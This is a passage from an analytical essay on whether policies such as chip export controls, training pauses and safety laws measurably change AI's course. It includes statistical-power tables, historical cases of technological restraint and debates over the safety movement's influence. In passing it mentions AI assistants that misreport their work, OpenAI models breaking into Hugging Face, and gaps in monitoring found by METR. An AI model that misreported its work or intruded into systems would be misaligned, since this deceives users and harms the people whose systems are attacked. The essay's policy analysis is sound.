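The lag that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and the end of 2025 averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. As a rule of thumb, a range like this is about four standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is about 10 / 4 = 2.5 months. A single new reading stands out if it is about two standard deviations from the average. A policy would therefore have to add about five months to the lag, bringing it to 12, before the effect would stand out in a single reading.

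Averaging several readings helps. With *n* independent readings before a policy and *n* after it, the smallest change in the average that stands out is:

2 × 2.5 × √(2/n) months

The last column of the table gives the chance that a study would detect a policy that really had added two months.

| Readings on each side | Time needed on each side, at one reading a quarter | Smallest change that stands out | Chance of detecting a real two-month effect |
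|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 3.5 months | About a fifth |
| 8 | 2 years | 2.5 months | About a third |
| 12 | 3 years | 2.0 months | About half |
| 25 | 6 years | 1.4 months | About four-fifths |

Epoch's series began in 2023, so it provides at most about eight quarterly readings on each side of a policy. With that many readings, a study would miss a real effect of two months about two times in three. Two months is the middle of the range that the chip controls plausibly added by the end of 2025, which is one to three months. A study that did detect such an effect would probably exaggerate it. With four readings on each side, for example, a study would detect only a measured change of 3.5 months or more, nearly twice the true effect.

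These figures are optimistic. Quarterly readings are not independent, because the lag grows between Chinese releases. The 14-month maximum, for example, comes from the single period between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and May 2024, when a Chinese model passed it. The controls were also in force throughout, so they may have caused some of the variation.

The scores used to measure the gap between Chinese and American models are uncertain too. In Epoch's data from December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2. The score of 145.3 put it about five months behind American models when Alibaba released it that September. At the top of the interval, it would have beaten GPT-5, then the best American model, and at the bottom it would have been at least seven months behind.

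### Two limits that no method removes

Governments and companies have hardly tried strong interventions. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, but the Trump administration dropped it before its main obligations took effect, Woodward and Rogoyski report. No government has stopped all frontier training. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks appears to be the longest that a leading company has announced for a training run.

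The effect of a weak policy is a poor guide to the effect of a strong one. Suppose a country gets computing power by four routes, each supplying a quarter of the total. A government closes one route, and the other three make up three-quarters of the lost supply, so the country loses about 6% of its computing power. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of 25% for closing every route, but the country would actually lose 100%, because no route would remain to make up the loss. Such an estimate could also be too high, since a severe policy might provoke retaliation or investment that a mild one would not.

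Dario Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier has the same problem. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. She argues that fear of losing a race makes people pick out evidence that China is catching up, even though China is consistently months behind on benchmarks. If she is right, measuring the lag more precisely would not settle when the United States has a large enough lead to slow down.

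The other limit is that the final outcomes have not happened yet. When a policy takes years to work, Abadie suggests measuring something that predicts the outcome. Doctors can use blood pressure this way because long experience connects it to strokes, but nobody has comparable experience connecting a capability lag or a safety framework to an avoided catastrophe. A record without accidents also proves little about safety. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

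*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objects to the view that governments should wait for strong evidence before they regulate AI, which California's governor gave as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. It argues that waiting biases policy towards risks that are easy to measure and makes the missing evidence harder to collect. It also points out that five of the seventeen researchers behind a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had not disclosed ties to AI companies. This is a reason to read the call carefully, but it doesn't refute it, and the seventeen asked for a high standard of evidence only for policies that commit governments heavily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state, recommends historical comparisons, modelling and simulation where nobody has yet observed the harm. These methods can show which outcomes are plausible, but their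 results depend on the researchers' assumptions.

### Studies that researchers could start now

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad is the best opportunity to study chip controls. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get licences, so researchers still have time to publish their method before they see any results. In a synthetic control study, they could choose the weights now from past data, so that they couldn't later pick a comparison that suits their conclusion. They should measure outcomes the rule affects directly, such as how many chips each company rents and how large its training runs are, because the effect on these should be much bigger than the effect on the lag. They would need licence records from the US Commerce Department, rental data from cloud operators and the dates when companies began training.

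Differences between countries make it easier to study how delayed access affects users. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examined a platform that had given its AI tool to users in some countries but not in others. The study preregistered most of its analysis, used Australia as the main comparison and checked the result with a synthetic control that included New Zealand and India. It counted everyone with access as affected, whether or not they used the tool, because people who choose to use a tool differ from those who don't. GovAI has already collected dates for 375 model releases, so a similar study of Europe needs only weekly figures, by country, from a large website for programmers or writers.

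The Illinois law's main duties begin in 2028, so researchers have time to collect a baseline. Starting now, they could score companies' safety documents every six months, using the 30 indicators from the study of the White House commitments. The scorers should not know which version of a document came first. Researchers would also need to score companies that the law does not cover, probably smaller or foreign ones, for comparison. They would have to save a copy of every document, because companies revise them. The scores would measure only what companies publish, so researchers would also need outside audits to find out whether practices changed.

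Process tracing could begin as soon as companies grant access. A company could give an outside auditor a sealed, dated copy of its training schedule before it decides on any delay. If Anthropic had done this, an auditor could now confirm how long its latest delay is. The states suing OpenAI may also obtain internal documents, and any that become public could show why the company paused training in September 2026.

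## Would AI have developed much the same whatever was decided?

Better studies could show how many chips or months a policy affected, but some people think these effects hardly matter because AI will end up in the same place anyway. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* argues that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only cause delay. The argument suits Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, because nobody can blame a company for an outcome it could not change. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others.

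### The argument, step by step

1. Several developers can build frontier models. Three American companies set all the recent records, and the best Chinese companies trail by only four to eight months.
2. Each has strong reasons to continue. Better models bring in revenue, and governments want economic and military advantages over their rivals.
3. Ideas spread. Developers publish methods, staff change employers, and a company can train its model on a better model's answers.
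4. Developers find ways round restrictions. When the United States limited chip sales, Chinese companies smuggled chips, rented them abroad and bought Chinese ones.
5. So if one developer stops, another soon builds much the same AI.
6. AI's course is therefore overdetermined, and no decision can change it much.

There is good evidence that a single developer is replaceable, but the claim that AI would have developed much the same whatever was decided also covers what would happen if every developer stopped. Suppose five developers, working independently, would reach some dangerous ability in January, March, May, July and the following January. If only the first stopped, the ability would arrive two months later, and if the first four stopped, it would arrive a year later.

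| Who stops | When the ability first appears |
|---|---|
| Nobody | January |
| The leader | March |
| The leading two | May |
| The leading three | July |
| The leading four | The following January |
| All five | Not while the rule lasts |

Stopping each of the first three developers adds two months of delay, stopping the fourth adds another six, and stopping the fifth delays the result for as long as the rule lasts. An observer who saw only the first three stopped might wrongly conclude that stopping developers never causes much delay. If the followers had been copying the leader, stopping the leader would also delay them.

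Real developers are less independent than these five. Two alarm clocks don't guarantee waking if both are plugged into the same socket, because one power cut can silence both. Most frontier developers depend on chips from TSMC, which depends on Dutch machines. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposed using this kind of dependence to cap the computing power anyone may use to train or run a model, with security features in the chips to verify compliance. No government adopted such a cap, and by 2025 xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 24 times the computing power used for GPT-4. A cap would also become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computing power, unless governments kept lowering it.

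Some industry leaders now question inevitability too. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged companies to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. He thought a good outcome would probably require the whole industry to change what it does, which fits the table above.

### How competition selects technologies

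Technological determinism is the view that technology largely follows its own course and shapes society. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a mechanism for it, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. Countries and companies are free to reject a powerful technology, but those that do lose wars, customers or influence to those that adopt it. The losers then copy the winners or disappear. Eventually the technology is everywhere, even if many people would have preferred to live without it.

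Dafoe thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. Individual decisions matter more over a few years and among a handful of companies, because competitors often don't have time to overtake those who refuse a useful technology, as they do over a century and across the world. The attempts to change AI's course all date from the past seven years.

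Competition also favours only what helps a competitor win. A company whose assistant misreports its work will lose customers, so competition encourages some kinds of safety. It does much less to prevent harm to people who are not customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack, so protections for them most need a deliberate decision.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, doubts that companies are trapped in a race they would all rather leave. He said so in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), an essay arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches the best people at almost everything, is not inevitable. Companies already bear much of the risk, because an AI that killed everyone would kill its makers too. Barnett thinks they go fast because they judge the risk to be worth taking. If he is right, evidence of greater danger would slow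 them down, which is hard to reconcile with Mechanize's claim that the future is already written.

A company that expects a rival to build dangerous AI anyway may see little extra risk in building it first. The chief executives who called for a slower pace in 2026 paused their own work for days or weeks, and mostly said they could go further only if others joined them.

Countries face the same problem. The researcher Carl Shulman, also replying to Sharpe, warned that if the United States paused without an agreement, its lead over China would shrink, leaving less time for safety work when it mattered most. Another commenter suggested three ways this could turn out differently:

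- China might gain such a large lead that it could afford to be careful.
- China might feel less hurry and pause too.
- China might slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling American chips.

Shulman saw some truth in the last possibility but thought the gap would still close. The evidence on distillation suggests the same. Chinese developers could probably reach the level of the paused American models within months, but would then have to make further advances on their own, with much less computing power.

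### Is this century unusually influential?

Whether decisions can change AI's course also matters to philosophers. Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history", a dangerous and decisive period for humanity. William MacAskill (2020) tried to make this idea precise in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, where he defines a time's influentialness as the expected good that someone can do by spending a given amount of money or effort then, instead of investing it for later. An extinction risk that nobody could reduce would not make a time influential, however large it was. So if AI's course were fixed, AI could transform the world this century without making the century influential in MacAskill's sense.

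MacAskill thinks it unlikely that people alive today are among the most influential ever. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that any one person is among the top million is one in a million trillion, before looking at the evidence. He says the best evidence for the opposite view is unusually fast technological progress, which makes it more likely that people will soon invent whatever decides the future. This supports that view only if they can affect how the invention turns out. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments against that view and finds his definition of "influential" ambiguous.

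Under MacAskill's definition, people are influential only if they also know what they are doing. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped all later history, but had no way of knowing it, would not count. Nor would a government that could pause AI but could not tell whether a pause would make things better or worse.

Some people can have a lot of influence even when an outcome is overdetermined. Suppose a pause works only if five companies agree, and four already have. A campaign that raises the chance of the fifth agreeing by one percentage point will probably change nothing, but its expected value is one per cent of the value of the whole pause.

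MacAskill has since argued that the future could still go in different ways even if advanced AI were bound to arrive. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a country or company that became dominant after building AGI could write a constitution, give an AI the goal of enforcing it, and store copies of that AI in several places, so that the rules lasted indefinitely. A lead of a few months might determine which country or company did so. This scenario requires AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue more generally that today's values, institutions and distribution of power could become permanent.

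### Technologies that people held back

Grace bases much of her case against inevitability on valuable technologies that people have pursued slowly or not at all, for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. Development can also be slow when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Penicillin is a better comparison for AI in the 2000s, when few researchers worked on neural networks, than for AI now, when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

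Grace also argues that the incentive to build dangerous AI may be an illusion, because a superintelligence that would probably destroy its makers is worthless to them, and they would build it only by mistake. She adds that people can stop doing something without a world government to enforce it. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, for example, because it now seems odd, though no law forbids it. Ideas don't always spread freely either. In the 1940s, physicists arranged with journals to hold back nuclear research that might have helped Germany.

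Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, gave up or never built. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he writes that many people at the time thought such technologies were inevitable. He thinks we probably undercount these decisions because undeployed technologies are hard to study. Abandoned projects leave no product and often few public records, so a history of famous inventions makes progress look more certain than it was.

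Errors can also go the other way. Early electric cars may have lost to petrol cars because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, or because batteries were too weak until recently. Only the first explanation involves a choice that could easily have gone differently. Maas says many of his cases need further study, and nobody has a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop, so we can't use his total to estimate how often restraint works.

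Three of the usual examples resemble AI to different degrees.

Grace says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. One regulator apparently held back a valuable technology for decades, and no company elsewhere supplied a vaccine instead. But most of the deaths were in poor countries, where vaccine makers earn little, so the commercial incentive was far weaker than it is for AI.

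Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI, because it is valuable and needs large, expensive sites that governments can find and license. Public opposition and rising costs slowed it in the United States and Germany, while France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. Restraint therefore affected which countries had the technology more than whether it existed. A country without reactors could burn coal or gas without falling far behind its neighbours, but there might be no such substitute for advanced AI.

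**Biological weapons** are the best test of Dafoe's theory of military competition. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and most countries later joined a 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing them for about two decades. Grace herself wonders whether the weapons are not very useful. If they aren't useful, Dafoe's theory implies that most countries would give them up, so the example is weak evidence that countries would give up AI.

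### What a small effect can and can't show

Interventions so far have mostly had small effects on AI's progress. This could be because AI's course is fixed or because the interventions were weak.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that chip controls make no difference to China's lag and that they add two months. A study with two years of data on each side of a rule would find no effect about 95% of the time if there was none, and about 67% of the time if the rule added two months. Finding no effect should therefore multiply the odds that there is none by 0.95 / 0.67, or about 1.4, which raises the probability from 50% to 59%. For comparison, MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for significance multiplies the odds by about three.

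Finding a two-month delay would not settle the question either, because Mechanize accepts that barriers cause delays. The two explanations differ most in their predictions about strong interventions, which governments have hardly tried.

Working around a control can also change a developer's path. A company that relies on distillation can follow but not lead, and one that rents chips abroad can lose them to a new rule. The controls did not stop China from building good models, but they pushed it towards domestic chips and probably increased its lag somewhat. These effects may be details to someone who cares only whether China has powerful AI, but they are a large part of the outcome for someone who cares which country leads.

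Even when a technology is almost certain to be built, who gets it first and how widely it spreads can remain open. After scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, somebody was very likely to build an atomic bomb. But it mattered that the United States did so before Germany, and that nine countries have such weapons today instead of dozens. Similarly, if several companies are bound to build an AI model that can break into hospital networks, people could still affect whether defenders get it first and whether anyone can download it.

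Rapid copying also weakens one of the main arguments for racing. Abiri points out that if rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safety rules to move faster gains only a brief lead, while its people go without those rules for much longer. Anyone who thinks AI's course is fixed but wants deregulation so that their country can win has to explain why a lead would last this time.

### Did the AI safety movement change anything?

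People who try to make AI safer may be as replaceable as developers. People argued over this in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. A former journalist wrote that he had been wrong in 2015 to dismiss the movement's interest in AI. People he met at a conference that year later helped found the field of interpretability, which studies what happens inside models, shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude, and started the safety group Redwood Research.

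One sceptic accepted that these people had predicted AI's progress well but doubted that they had changed it. The sceptic argued that films such as *The Terminator* had already made people afraid of hostile machines. Companies would have studied how their models work anyway, the sceptic said, because customers don't want a black box, and any company that wanted a reliable product would test for rogue behaviour. Australia was considering an AI safety institute, but its government seemed more worried about deepfakes and jobs than about extinction.

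Defenders of the movement pointed to better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and programmes that train safety researchers. They argued that having these earlier is valuable even if they would have come eventually. Another participant objected that these are steps on the way to safety, and that listing them does not show that they reduced any risk or depended on the movement. A defender answered that nobody could have prevented an AI disaster yet because AI had not been capable of causing one.

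A more damaging criticism was that the movement may have sped AI up. The participant who raised it, who had not studied the history closely, suggested that early members had helped to interest future company leaders in powerful AI and had supported the founding of OpenAI. If this started the race sooner, the movement may have done harm. But then at least the timing of AI development was not fixed, and a critic who makes this argument can't also say that the movement changed nothing.

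One participant roughly counted how often researchers cited each company's recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked ahead of OpenAI, and other companies were far behind. If customers' dislike of black boxes were enough to explain this research, other companies that sell AI should be doing more of it. Several of Anthropic's founders had close ties to the movement, so the count is some evidence of its influence. But the count doesn't adjust for differences in the companies' size or in how much they publish.

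METR's influence is easier to trace, since OpenAI extended its monitoring after METR found gaps in it, though OpenAI had other reasons to act too. A commercial auditor might have found the same gaps if OpenAI had hired one, so the movement may have made this kind of scrutiny happen sooner.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Even if nobody can change what developers build, people may be able to change what it does to society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by how far AI could transform society and how much stands between a capable model and its effects. They use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and transform society. They say many AI chief executives hold this view, and they include some of the industry's strongest critics because those critics concentrate on slowing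 AI's capabilities as the main way to keep people safe.

Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available, so they accept much of the argument about replaceable developers. But they think people and organisations change more slowly than models do, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, and lawmakers and regulators can decide whether to make them faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that large economic and social effects would take decades.

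Their position is persuasive for medicine, law and most office work, where someone has to approve a new tool and reorganise work around it. It is less persuasive for attacks, because no institution had to adopt anything before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The main defence Kapoor and colleagues recommend is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, but that also depends on slow-moving institutions.

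They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. AI's recent successes in mathematics are consistent with this, because mathematicians and computers can check a proof. If AI agents start to produce good open-ended research, that will weaken one of the reasons to expect slow change.

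### What would change each side's mind?

| Someone who believes that ... | should change their mind if ... |
|---|---|
| AI's course is fixed | A strict limit binds every leading developer for a year or more, and they still haven't made up the lost time several years later |
| Decisions can change AI's course | The United States closes nearly every route to its chips, and Chinese models stay four to eight months behind for years |
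| People can refuse valuable technologies | Closer study of Maas's cases shows that people mostly gave up technologies that didn't work or didn't pay |
| The safety movement changed little | Company records show that particular people or groups persuaded managers to adopt safety practices they had rejected |
| The safety movement changed a lot | Companies with no ties to the movement adopt the same practices at about the same time, for commercial reasons |
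| Institutions set the pace of AI's effects | New abilities have large effects within months, even in countries with very different rules |
| Capability sets the pace | Models improve greatly for several more years, while productivity and the number of new medicines barely change |

Some of this evidence could arrive soon, because enforcement of the November 2026 chip rule will give early information about China's lag and historians could study Maas's cases now. But only a government, or several acting together, could impose a strict limit on every developer. Officials who think such a limit would be futile won't try it, so they won't find out whether it would work.

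People who think decisions matter can protect their view from evidence in a different way. Whenever an intervention has little effect, they can say it was too weak and ask for a stronger one. To make their view testable, they would have to say in advance how strong an intervention must be and how long a delay they expect from it.
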